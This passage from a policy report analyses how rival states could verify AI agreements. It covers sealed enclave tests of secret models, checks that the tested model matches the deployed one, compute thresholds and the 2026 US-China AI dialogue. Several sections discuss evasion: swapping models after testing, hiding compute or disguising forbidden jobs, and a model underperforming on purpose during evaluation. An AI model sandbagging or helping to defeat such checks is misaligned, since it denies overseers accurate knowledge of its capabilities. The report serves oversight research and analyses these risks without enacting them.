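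The inspectors have to trust that the light isn't wired to turn green regardless of the measurement, and the host that the box doesn't store or transmit the spectrum. Whichever side builds the box can easily reassure itself but can hardly reassure the other, and once the box has measured a real component, the host won't let anyone take it away for examination. One remedy is to build several identical boxes. The inspectors pick one at random for the measurement and another to take home and dismantle, and the host does the same. A builder who had hidden something in the boxes would then run a high risk of discovery, as long as the electronics were simple enough for an examiner to recognise what didn't belong.

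Inspectors would have needed to measure only a random sample of the containers. The experts based their sample sizes on the assumption that a state could gain a strategic advantage by taking back about 1 percent of the stock. If a host had secretly emptied 10 of 1,000 containers, inspectors who measured 260 at random would have had about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the empty ones.

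### Ready, and never used

In 2002 the joint working group reported that it had found no technical obstacle to such inspections. It had essentially agreed on how to start them at two storage sites, Mayak in Russia and the K-Area facility at Savannah River in the United States. The previous November, the two governments had been close to approving a model agreement that either could sign with the IAEA.

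Neither government signed one. A separate plutonium deal in 2000 had drawn attention away from the project, and the Bush and Putin administrations cared less about it than their predecessors had. Shea later said they decided to "end the effort, call it a success, and walk away". The system was judged sound only by the people who had designed it, so nobody knows how well it would have worked against a host that was trying to cheat.

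Britain and Norway continued the work on a smaller scale. Hoibraten (2011) describes theirs as the first collaboration between a nuclear and a non-nuclear state on verifying warhead dismantlement. They swapped roles, with Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, playing the host with secrets to protect and Britain playing the inspector, so that a Norwegian mistake could not give away a real warhead design. In June 2009 the British team visited a mock dismantlement plant in Norway to monitor the disposal of an imaginary warhead. The two countries also tried out two information barriers they had designed together, which was the technology's first field test under their programme, according to the UK government (2010). *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and United Kingdom, 2015) describes further research on the barriers and on how much access a host should allow. No treaty required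 the two countries to use the barriers or allow access.

The seismologists' monitoring network did find a use, because governments finally wanted a test ban. Verification tools take years to develop and are useless without an agreement to verify. But if negotiators wait for an agreement before starting on the tools, they may be unable to check the commitments they want to make.

### A sealed test for AI

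An AI version of the plutonium test has to protect two secrets and, ideally, reveal only the score. The developer hides the model's weights, because anyone who copies them has the model. The test questions also have to be hidden from the developer, who could otherwise train the model to answer them well, or badly on purpose.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors take physical measurements that any trained expert can check against an objective standard, while there is no comparable way to measure in advance the harm an AI system might do. No equipment can remove this difference. A sealed test can prove that a model got a particular score, but two governments could still argue indefinitely about whether that score means the model is safe.

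Engineers first tried the idea in 2024 with a model and questions that were already public, so no secrets were at risk. Anthropic supplied the model (GPT-2), Britain's AI Security Institute supplied the biology questions, and the software organisation OpenMined provided the sealed environment. The test took under two hours, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025).

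The first test with real secrets came in 2026, when Trask, Messing and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights are secret, on questions that no model had ever processed (*Double Blind Evals*, 2026). The questions came from MLCommons, a group that builds AI tests, and covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) acted as the tester. In a separate test, Singapore's AI safety institute used its own secret questions.

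A test between rivals would begin with the developer handing over a cryptographic hash of its model, a short string of characters computed from the model's file. Changing a single number in the model produces a completely different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the file. The hash therefore commits the developer to one particular model without revealing it. It should also cover the code that runs the model, since changing three software settings moved GLM-5.3's score from 4 to 52 percent.

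The two sides then send their secrets to a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory with keys that never leave the hardware. The chip's manufacturer has built secret numbers into the chip and published certificates that authenticate it. Before sending anything, each side requests a signed list of fingerprints of all the software the enclave is running and compares them with the fingerprints of software both sides have approved. This check is most convincing if the software is public, because either side can then rebuild it from the source code and check that the fingerprints match.

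Both sides may want to hide some of their own code as well, but hidden code could leak the other side's secrets. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side redact the sensitive parts if the redacted code uses only basic operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. Once both sides have approved the program, the enclave runs it, releases the result to the agreed recipients, and shuts down.

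### How the seal can break

The chip is the hardest part to trust. Trask and colleagues explain that the enclave protects its users only if the computers' operator and the chip's maker don't conspire against them. In the 2026 test, Google ran the computers and also owned the model. Google's services signed and checked the enclave's report on its own software, and some of Google's code was too difficult to rewrite in a form that AVERI could fully inspect. AVERI knew this and accepted the arrangement, but a Chinese ministry with secret questions about cyberattacks would surely reject it.

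Beijing would also have to trust the hardware, an Nvidia H100 processor with memory protection from Intel. The H100 is among the chips that Washington barred from sale to China in 2022. An American agency would have the same worry about a Huawei chip. Inspectors might examine a random sample of plutonium detectors, but doing the same with AI chips is much less reassuring because a modern one has tens of billions of transistors. Nobody can verify the entire structure of a finished chip without destroying it, according to *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

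Test results can reveal too much. In the 2026 test, AVERI's staff read and judged the model's answers instead of receiving only a score. That was harmless between partners, but in a test of biological weapons knowledge, the answers could give a rival the dangerous instructions the test was checking for. A program inside the enclave would have to mark the answers instead, and both sides would have to trust its judgement. Even scores alone can reveal too much if the tester can run unlimited tests. By submitting one question at a time, the tester could map which dangerous tasks the model can do, so the two sides should agree on the number of runs beforehand.

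A perfect seal would not stop a model from underperforming on purpose. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scher and Thiergart (2024) say it may be impossible to prove that testers have drawn out the full abilities of a sufficiently advanced model. They add that thorough testers often want to retrain a model or look inside it, which is difficult when the other side must approve every program.

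The test used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite running on a single chip, and it still needs to be extended to the largest models, which run on many. The enclave added less than 5 percent to the computing work, so speed should not be a problem. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code reviews took most of the effort, and a US-China test would presumably need more of both.

### Is the tested model the deployed one?

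A company could submit a model that refuses to help with hacking, pass the sealed test, and then sell access to a different model. The fingerprint proves only which model took the test. To expose the switch, someone has to get a fingerprint of the model customers are using and compare it with the first.

That means running the deployed model in enclaves too, on every server, with hardware that the other state trusts. Scher and Thiergart considered the problem solved in principle and estimated that a working system would take one to four years to develop. They rated its feasibility as medium, partly because Nvidia did not design its enclaves to resist advanced physical attacks, which a government could carry out.

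Routine updates also complicate verification, because developers often change a model between an outside test and its release, and any change, even a harmless one, produces a new fingerprint. Scher and Thiergart suggest tamper-resistant records that could show whether the new model is a slightly altered version of the old one. But even a slight alteration can be harmful, since a small amount of extra training can remove a model's refusals. The safest rule would be to repeat the test after every change, but developers who update their models every few weeks would resist it.

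Even perfect checks on the company's servers would miss undeclared computers. A military laboratory could be running a more capable model in a building unknown to inspectors. A state can prove that a certain model is on a certain server, but to prove that it has no other model, it must account for every computer that could run one.

Outsiders can get weaker evidence without the company's help by repeating part of the test through the public service and seeing whether the answers look similar. A company determined to cheat might recognise the testers and give them the cautious model, but it would have to do so every time.

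Open-weight models avoid some of this trouble. Anyone can calculate the fingerprint of a published file, so American and Chinese teams can confirm that they tested the same model, and that it is the one the public can download. They can't tell whether the developer's own servers run that version.

The Trilateral experts faced much the same gap and accepted it. Their green light would have shown that a container held weapons-grade plutonium, but not that a warhead had been taken apart. This was still useful because removing plutonium from military use was valuable wherever it came from. Knowing that an AI model passed a test is worth much less if nobody uses that model.

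### What is ready

Researchers have produced three long studies of how states could verify AI agreements: the Oxford report, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute report, and a RAND working paper, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). The studies agree on a good deal, but they are not fully independent. Aaron Scher worked on two of them, and Miles Brundage of AVERI worked on a different two, the Oxford and RAND studies, as well as on the sealed test of Gemini.

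Baker and colleagues divide verification into four parts. Inspectors must establish that declared models and their outputs came from where the state says they did, that these models follow the rules, that known data centres aren't doing anything undeclared, and that there are no hidden data centres. A state that wants to cheat will do so where it is least likely to be caught. If inspectors would catch 95 percent of false declarations but only 20 percent of hidden data centres, the state will build a hidden data centre, and the whole system will have a 20 percent chance of catching it.

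Baker and colleagues at RAND propose checking claims with six largely separate kinds of evidence. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that tap the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things such as electricity use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spies. Baker and colleagues consider these human methods almost ready but can't say how well they work, since that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. They expect that cheaters could get around the technical methods until engineers make substantial progress.

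*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classifies ordinary inspections of data centres as usable now, though they are labour-intensive and can't provide continuous monitoring. It cites a proposed scale of audits whose highest level, designed to detect active deception, is not yet feasible.

| What inspectors would check | Estimated readiness | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Which chips are in a declared data centre | Usable now through visits | *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* |
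| Violations known to staff | Nearly ready, but effectiveness unclear | Baker and colleagues |
| How a data centre used its computing time | Medium feasibility, under a year of development | Scher and Thiergart |
| Whether the tested and deployed models match | Medium feasibility, one to four years of development | Scher and Thiergart |
| Whether data centres obey rules on AI | Not possible today, possible after five years of serious effort | Harack and colleagues |
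| Whether AI-enabled weapons obey rules | Very limited today, still limited after five years | Harack and colleagues |

These estimates start from when the work is funded, so the passage of time alone doesn't bring the methods closer. Harack and colleagues say that without political will, AI computing will remain largely unverifiable.

Their own design is meant to avoid relying on an untrusted chip. Both states would inspect network equipment and install it in each other's data centres, where it would record fingerprints of all the traffic. This equipment doesn't need the most advanced manufacturing, so they could make it together in an older factory and examine it thoroughly. They would also build a neutral data centre whose data neither could read. When a question arose, the state under inspection would send the original data there. The computers would confirm that it matched the recorded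 fingerprints, and a program would check it against the rules.

The design is good in theory, and Harack and colleagues think engineers could develop some equipment of this kind in months, but they acknowledge that nobody knows what the scheme would cost or how long it would take to install widely. Scher and Thiergart call a data centre that both sides trust "a tall order", and the two states would first have to agree on which country to put it in. Work on the network equipment has continued with *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which proposes a way to record a group of chips' traffic without any processor that both sides must trust. Other methods would still be needed to determine whether the recorded work was allowed.

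Some verification tools may reach the market because of export controls. American officials want to know whether exported chips have stayed where the buyer said they would be. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes checking this by timing how long a chip takes to answer trusted servers. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds, round trip, can be at most about 200 kilometres from the server. The method is barely intrusive, and the paper argues that using it for export controls would be good practice for later AI agreements. It might be good practice for the engineers, but China would first encounter the technology as a way of denying it chips, which is a poor introduction to a tool meant to serve both sides.

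### Counting operations

Many proposed agreements would apply only to models trained with more than a certain number of arithmetic operations, usually 10²⁶. Inspectors like such thresholds because they can count chips without seeing anything secret inside them.

The number of chips a developer needs is the total number of operations divided by what one chip can do in the available time. Suppose a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and the training lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds:

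10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 29,000 chips

Twice as many chips could finish in half the time. A data centre with 5,000 such chips would take more than a year and a half, so inspectors could largely ignore it unless its owner linked it to other data centres.

Under compute accounting, larger operators would have to show what their chips had been doing. The operator would log every job, inspectors would check a sample, and together they would add up the chip-hours to see whether enough remained unexplained for a forbidden training run. To check a job, they might rerun part of it on computers that both sides trust and compare the results.

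Comparing declared computation with chip activity is difficult because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a declared run of 10²⁵ operations in which the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. An honest operator would appear to have unexplained activity, while a dishonest one could hide other work by claiming it was repeated calculation. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that users could also disguise a forbidden job as a permitted one, much as jailbreaks get past a model's safety filters.

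In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) worked out how AI companies could publish, every two weeks, how much computing they devote to making their models more capable, with an outside auditor to check the figures. They consider their basic method too easy to cheat, but believe extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even if a company had strong reasons to deceive the auditor.

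For an operator with 500,000 chips, a 6 percent error is 30,000 chips, just enough to hide a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. Dean and Larsen were measuring something slightly different, and their auditor would have a company's cooperation, so a foreign inspector's error would probably be larger.

### What a threshold misses

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). An agreement that covered only models above this threshold would not have covered any of them, however dangerous they were.

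Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, drew the same conclusion about regulation. 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports his view that a threshold of 10²⁶ training FLOPs alone can miss capable models, and that relying on it left the Hugging Face break-in outside the rules. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish also wants regulators to consider what a model can do and how fast AI is speeding up research.

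Lowering the limit tenfold makes verification about ten times harder. A run of 10²⁵ operations takes 2,900 chips for 100 days, or 0.6 percent of the chips in the earlier example. A 6 percent accounting error could hide ten such runs. A building with 2,900 chips is also much easier to hide than one with 29,000. RAND's methods are meant for activities that use thousands of chips for several months, so they could miss powerful models if efficiency improves further.

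backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on checking computing power. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic had said "most" models, which leaves room for its strongest ones, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. If the dangerous abilities appear only in models of that size, a threshold would still catch them. Nesov was guessing at the numbers, since Anthropic has not published them for each model. The reply is reasonable for now, but it gives negotiators less time than they might want, because Nesov also estimated that recent improvements could let developers match an older model with a third of the computing.

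Developers are considering a different measure. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories set limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's figures in response but warned that loss has drawbacks as a limit, including that it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems.

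Loss would suit a sealed test well because it is a single number that a computer can calculate without human judgement, and an enclave could report only whether it was above or below an agreed limit. In that respect, it is AI's closest equivalent to the mass of plutonium. But two models with the same loss could differ greatly in how well they hack, depending on their later training. Negotiators would probably need to check both loss, which they can verify, and the ability they care about, though they could end up having to choose between them.

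### Which kinds of joint work need verification

A joint working group could do most of its early work without any of this equipment. Experts can agree on definitions without verifying anything, because a definition can be unhelpful but not false. Agreeing on testing methods is almost as easy, since anyone who doubts a method can try it. Harack and colleagues judge that states can already share knowledge of AI risks on acceptable terms, provided the state sharing it is willing to risk its misuse.

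Parallel testing needs verification only when the model is secret. With an open-weight model, the two teams compare fingerprints to make sure they have the same file, and either can rerun a test if it doubts the other's score. With a closed model, the team that can't see it must either take the other's word or use a sealed test. To check that the tested model is the one the public is using, that team also needs the much harder check on deployment.

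Only the most ambitious work, confirming a state's claims about its secret models and data centres, depends on verification from the start. No existing method is good enough to support a US-China agreement of that kind if either government is determined to cheat. Human inspectors could make cheating harder, but both governments would have to let them in.

Engineers from both countries could still begin as Britain and Norway did, with a mock secret. They could put an open-weight model in a secure enclave, treat its weights as confidential, and challenge each other to steal them or fake the model's evaluation score. A successful attack would reveal a flaw without exposing anything secret, because the weights are already public.

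## May to December 2026: an official dialogue and an incident channel

In May 2026 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that their governments should hold talks on AI, and in September they promised to set up an incident channel. Neither government has said who would answer an alert on that channel. No source reports that the exchange promised for November took place.

### Beijing in May

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, the first visit to China by an American president in nine years. On the second day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol for AI safety, according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). He added that the talks were "wholesome" because the United States was "in the lead". If Washington talks only because it is ahead, it will have less reason to keep talking as Chinese models catch up.

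Answering a question at a daily briefing on 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that the presidents had held constructive exchanges on AI and agreed on a dialogue between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In Xinhua's report, Guo talked about developing AI and governing it better but mentioned neither a protocol nor safety. A protocol would normally contain rules that both sides follow, whereas a dialogue only commits them to meet. In September both governments used the word "dialogue".

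Specialists disagreed about how much the summit had achieved. In a 25 May article, Fudan University (2026) credited it with moving AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for strategic talks. Junmin Wang, a sociologist at the University of Memphis, wrote in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that it was "almost unfruitful" on science and technology. The two judgements are compatible on AI, because the presidents had restored official talks after a two-year gap but settled little about their content.

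The talks were still only a plan in July, when Chow reported that former American officials were arguing for them. In mid-September, Bessent said the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" from AI with China that weekend, according to Curi and Caputo (2026) in *Scoop*.

### New York in September

Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng, who leads China's trade negotiations, in New York on 20 September. Afterwards, Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Bessent compared AI to other activities that cross borders and said that the two leading AI powers needed to be more transparent with each other. ABC News' *Bessent* (2026), which carries the Associated Press report, notes that Chinese state media mentioned issues "relating to AI" but gave no details.

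*The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the officials kept chip export controls out of the discussion and that by the next day Beijing had not said whether it accepted the proposal. Beijing agreed before the week was over. It had complained about the controls for years, so its quick agreement suggests that it did not insist on settling them first.

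On 24 September He Yadong, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry, called the New York meeting the two countries' first dialogue on AI under their economic and trade consultations, Global Times reported. Officials had already held AI talks outside those consultations, in Geneva in 2024. When both governments announced the new AI Dialogue two days later, they referred to the "next" exchange, apparently because they counted New York as the first.

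### Two texts, one agreement

Xi made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. On the last day, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit had ended without a formal agreement on AI. Late that night the White House released a fact sheet announcing the dialogue and the incident channel, and the Chinese government published its own list of results on 26 September. The paper's statement was still partly right, because the governments published separate summaries rather than a joint, signed agreement.

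*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes the American and Chinese passages. The Chinese one is also in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Each passage is only three sentences long:

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
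| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The names differ because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence". According to Berkowitz, the White House said the two countries had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese government did not use that term in its own text, and Xinhua did not use it when reporting Xi's remarks on AI in November. Beijing may have accepted only that the Americans would use the term.

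In most technical writing, superintelligence means an AI far more capable than people at almost everything. If Chinese officials understood "SI incidents" in that sense, the channel would cover almost no incidents so far. Trump removed most of the ambiguity on 29 September with an executive order that replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in American government usage, as announced in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The two texts therefore probably cover the same technology, but officials who have to exchange urgent warnings would be wise to put in writing that the terms are equivalent.

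The dates could have caused a practical problem. An October meeting would have satisfied only the American text, while a meeting on 25 November would have satisfied the Chinese text, and the American one only if "by November" includes November. Neither government has explained the difference, which may be loose drafting. People on both sides expected a meeting in November.

The word "established" in the American text implies that the dialogue already exists, while "agree on the establishment" in the Chinese text implies only that the two sides have agreed to create it. The Chinese wording seems more accurate, since Xinhua reported in November that Bessent had said the two countries were still setting up the dialogue.

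In both texts, the governments promise to exchange views on risks and benefits. Neither text mentions joint tests or a standing group of experts, or defines an incident. *Building on progress in China–USA talks on AI* (2026), an essay by Lora Saalman and Fei Su of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), calls the November meeting a "follow-on technical dialogue", but neither government's passage uses the word "technical".

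### What Bessent added

Bessent gave a fuller American account on 10 November, at a gala dinner of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. The dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", Bessent said, and the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance it. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (ChinaTechNews.com staff, 2026) quotes the prepared remarks, which went beyond the September texts in three ways:

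- The two sides expected to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release.
- They also expected to exchange best practices for keeping "human judgment firmly in command of this technology".
- The channel would be a direct one, and the two sides would use it to alert each other to serious incidents.

Bessent said the governments "expect" to make the first two exchanges but had "agreed" to set up the channel, so even by the American account, only the channel was a commitment.

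The speech contained no promise to slow AI down. Bessent warned that the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Yeshiva World's *NO ILLUSIONS* (2026). Two days earlier, CBS had released an interview in which Trump said guardrails were acceptable as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. China's ambassador, Xie Feng, said at the same dinner as Bessent that cooperation might not solve every problem but that "none can be resolved without it".

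Xinhua's report on the dinner, by Shi and Liu (2026), in *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*, keeps the shared risks and the misunderstandings but leaves out everything in the list above. It would be easy to read too much into this, because the article covers several speakers in a few paragraphs and gives AI one sentence. Comparing it with other Chinese texts shows which omissions might matter:

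| Subject in Bessent's speech | Chinese text of 26 September | Xinhua on the speech, 12 November | Xinhua on the Shenzhen meeting, 19 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared risks | Risks and benefits of AI | Included | Xi called for guarding against safety risks |
| Misunderstandings | Absent | Included | Absent |
| Testing before release | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Human control | Absent | Absent | Xi called for it |
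| Warnings of incidents | A channel for AI incidents | Absent | Absent |

Testing before release is the only subject missing from all three, and it is the one a joint technical working group would need most. Chinese officials may have agreed to it privately, and some Chinese experts, such as Xiao Qian, support exchanges on evaluation, but so far only the American government has publicly put it on the agenda.

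### Shenzhen, and a missing meeting

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The presidents also agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. Xinhua did not mention the AI Dialogue or the incident channel.

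Trump told NBC News that both leaders thought guardrails "at a minimal level" would be good. When asked what that level was, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to B.T.'s *Trump* (2026), a Danish article based on Reuters. Xinhua's account includes neither guardrails nor the human role in military AI that Bessent described the next day. If the two leaders agreed on guardrails without defining them, nobody can yet check whether either country is observing them.

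The mood between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen was friendly, with a brief hug, but the disputes over AI chips and export controls continued (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

Both governments had promised an exchange under the AI Dialogue around this time. It was still due two days before the Shenzhen meeting, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). On 23 November, Brookings held an online discussion, *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), on how the two countries were taking the dialogue and the channel forward. No source reports that officials held the exchange, or lists who attended or what they decided.

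There are at least three possible explanations. The governments might have counted the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen as the exchange, which would fit Bessent's remark that the meeting would advance the dialogue. Officials might have met without announcing it. Or the session might have been delayed.

The silence is weak evidence of a delay. Both governments had spoken publicly about the September session, with Bessent briefing reporters that day and China's commerce ministry confirming the AI talks later that week, but neither September text required them to publish anything. If the Shenzhen meeting was the exchange, it formally met the Chinese deadline, but the two presidents did not discuss definitions and so are very unlikely to have compared testing methods.

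The two leaders were due to meet for the fourth time that year in Miami, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). The occasion was the December G20 summit, which both had said in September they intended to attend.

### Why trade officials are in charge

Foreign ministries dominated the US-China summits of 2023 and 2024 that discussed AI, but economic officials took over in 2026. SIPRI lists Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer on the American side in both May and September, and Vice Premier He on the Chinese side. Li Chenggang, China's international trade representative, joined them in September.

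More business leaders also took part. The heads of Nvidia, Meta and Qualcomm travelled to Beijing with the American delegation in May, and China invited executives from ByteDance, Lenovo and Xiaomi to the state banquet. More than 20 chief executives attended the state dinner in Washington. They represented companies that make chips, computers and aircraft as well as AI models, and a state dinner is poorly suited to comparing test results.

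Saalman and Su think the change allowed the leaders to discuss more concrete measures, and there is a good case for this. Trade officials already meet regularly, and the New York talks were their eighth round, so nobody had to build a new forum for AI. Bessent and He can also take a proposal directly to their presidents, which helps explain how the channel went from an American suggestion to an agreed text in under a week. The US Treasury can draw on its experience in the Financial Working Group.

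The disadvantage is that a trade dispute could stop the AI talks. In early November Greer was pressing Beijing to keep its promises on farm purchases and rare earths, while Beijing objected to American trade restrictions. *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls for more balanced US-China trade ties* (Sedensky, 2026) described the trade truce as fragile and due to expire in January. If the trade negotiation failed, Beijing would have a more obvious reason to suspend AI talks that were part of it than it had to suspend the climate talks in 2022.

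It is unclear whether the AI talks are part of the trade consultations. China's commerce ministry placed the New York session under them, but the Chinese list of 26 September separates the two, with the trade consultations as item five and the AI Dialogue as item seven. If the dialogue has its own mandate from the presidents, it might survive a collapse of the trade talks. The governments could make this more likely by giving the dialogue its own schedule and leaders.

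If the same officials handle AI safety and trade, they might also be tempted to bargain one against the other. An American negotiator could offer a small concession on chips for access to Chinese test results, or a Chinese negotiator could withhold those results until Washington lowered a tariff. Bessent and He apparently avoided this in September by keeping chip controls out of the talks. They would have to keep doing so for technical experts to report risks honestly without worrying that their findings might weaken their side in another negotiation.

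Neither September text names a technical body. CAISI, the obvious American candidate, is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs export controls. Specialists from CAISI and from the Chinese ministries that took part in the 2024 Geneva talks may already be advising Bessent and He, but neither government has said so.

The new American task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force, has no announced part in the talks either. Trump announced it on 4 October and placed it under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, according to the Washington Examiner. It might help behind the scenes, since intelligence agencies are well placed to notice an AI incident abroad. But putting it in charge of the dialogue would be a mistake, because Chinese experts would have good reason to treat every technical question as attempted espionage.

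### A channel that nobody has described

The incident channel is the most concrete thing the two governments have promised, and some people have compared it to the Cold War "red telephone". But as of 17 November, the governments had not publicly explained who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes pointed out. Neither has announced that the channel is operating.

The channel's scope has also shifted. In New York, Bessent proposed it for AI incidents that could affect national security. The September texts dropped that condition and referred only to "SI incidents" or "AI incidents", which could include almost any malfunction. By November, Bessent was talking about prompt warnings of serious incidents involving a country's models. Experts have proposed more precise thresholds, but the two governments have not publicly adopted any.

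The wording could determine whether the channel covers an incident like the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The September texts seem to cover it, since it was plainly an AI incident. It is less clear that the break-in threatened national security, or that Washington would have considered it serious enough to report to Beijing when an American company's agents had caused it and no Chinese network was known to be affected.

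Open-weight models also complicate the duty to warn. If each government must warn the other about incidents involving its own country's models, China would have had to report the autumn attack on South Korean banks, in which the attacker reportedly used a DeepSeek model. But DeepSeek cannot see how people use downloaded copies, so Beijing might have learned of the attack no sooner than Washington did. In such cases, the duty would have to fall on whoever discovers the incident, and the published texts do not settle whether it does.

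It is also unclear how the AI channel would relate to the military one. In September the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible, and the Chinese government listed this separately from the AI results. If American officials reported a malfunctioning AI agent through the AI channel while Chinese officers asked about an attack through the military one, each side could be waiting for an answer through a different channel.

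## 2024 to 2026: the proposed designs compared

Since early 2024, researchers in both countries have published about ten plans for US-China talks on AI risk. Most propose that specialists compare testing methods and that governments warn each other of incidents. The plans differ on what else to discuss, whether companies should attend and when other countries should join. The researchers also struggle to say which officials would do the work, because neither government has decided which agency should judge how dangerous a frontier model is.

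### American designs

One early plan appeared on 27 April 2024, less than three weeks before the Geneva talks. CNAS's *A Blueprint for a Functional China-US Working Group on AI* (2024), which The Diplomat published in full, treats regular meetings as both the group's greatest need and the hardest thing to arrange. The group would begin with civilian AI by sharing standards and procedures for testing models. It could write new standards if enough members had technical skills, but CNAS thought exchanging existing ones would be easier. CNAS also wanted each country to be able to report safety incidents credibly to the other.

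The CNAS proposal included two military questions that most later plans avoid. The first was what ships should do when a naval drone stops responding to its operators while both navies are nearby. The second was how each country would put human control of nuclear launches into practice. The Lima statement that November did not answer the second question.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, has developed its design in stages. After the May 2026 summit, Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, proposed a line whose sole purpose would be urgent warnings. They pointed out that the existing telephone link between the two defence ministries needs 48 hours' notice for a call, and that the people who use such lines lack AI expertise. Their channel would be voluntary and civilian, and would carry technical facts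 but no intelligence or accusations of blame. Officials would also send routine messages over it so that it would work in an emergency.

IAPS's fuller plan surrounds that line with a standing body, the AI Risk and Incident Dialogue. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, give it four functions:

- agreeing on definitions and categories of AI risks and incidents
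- regularly sharing information about risks, incidents and each country's own rules
- setting up procedures for reporting an incident
- consulting after an incident and reviewing what happened

Under Godek and Elmgren's proposal, each government would appoint a representative to lead a coordinating group, with subgroups of technical officials, company representatives and cybersecurity specialists below it. The two governments would introduce the arrangement in phases. Godek and Elmgren adapted the format from the 1998 maritime agreement. Meetings under that agreement have continued after several crises but were of little use during them.

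The new body would include military hackers, but questions about military AI in the physical world, such as drones, would go to existing defence channels. This split is sensible, because an AI-driven intrusion can concern a bank's engineers as much as a military cyber command, whereas two navies can usually deal with a drone by themselves. The review after an incident is also useful, because without it the two governments could exchange warnings for years without learning whether they had understood each other.

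MacCarthy and Schonander prefer a simpler arrangement, in which government specialists meet regularly but do not negotiate. Their initial list of risks contains cyberattacks, help with weapons, and unreliable AI that could damage critical infrastructure, for example by writing defective code. The specialists would discuss how to make open-weight models safer without pressing China to stop publishing them.

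MacCarthy and Schonander wrote partly in reply to two more ambitious ideas. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would place some constraints on Chinese AI and modest ones on American AI. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, favours a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines on subjects such as model theft and AI-enabled cyber operations. MacCarthy and Schonander think red lines might come later, once the experts have built some trust.

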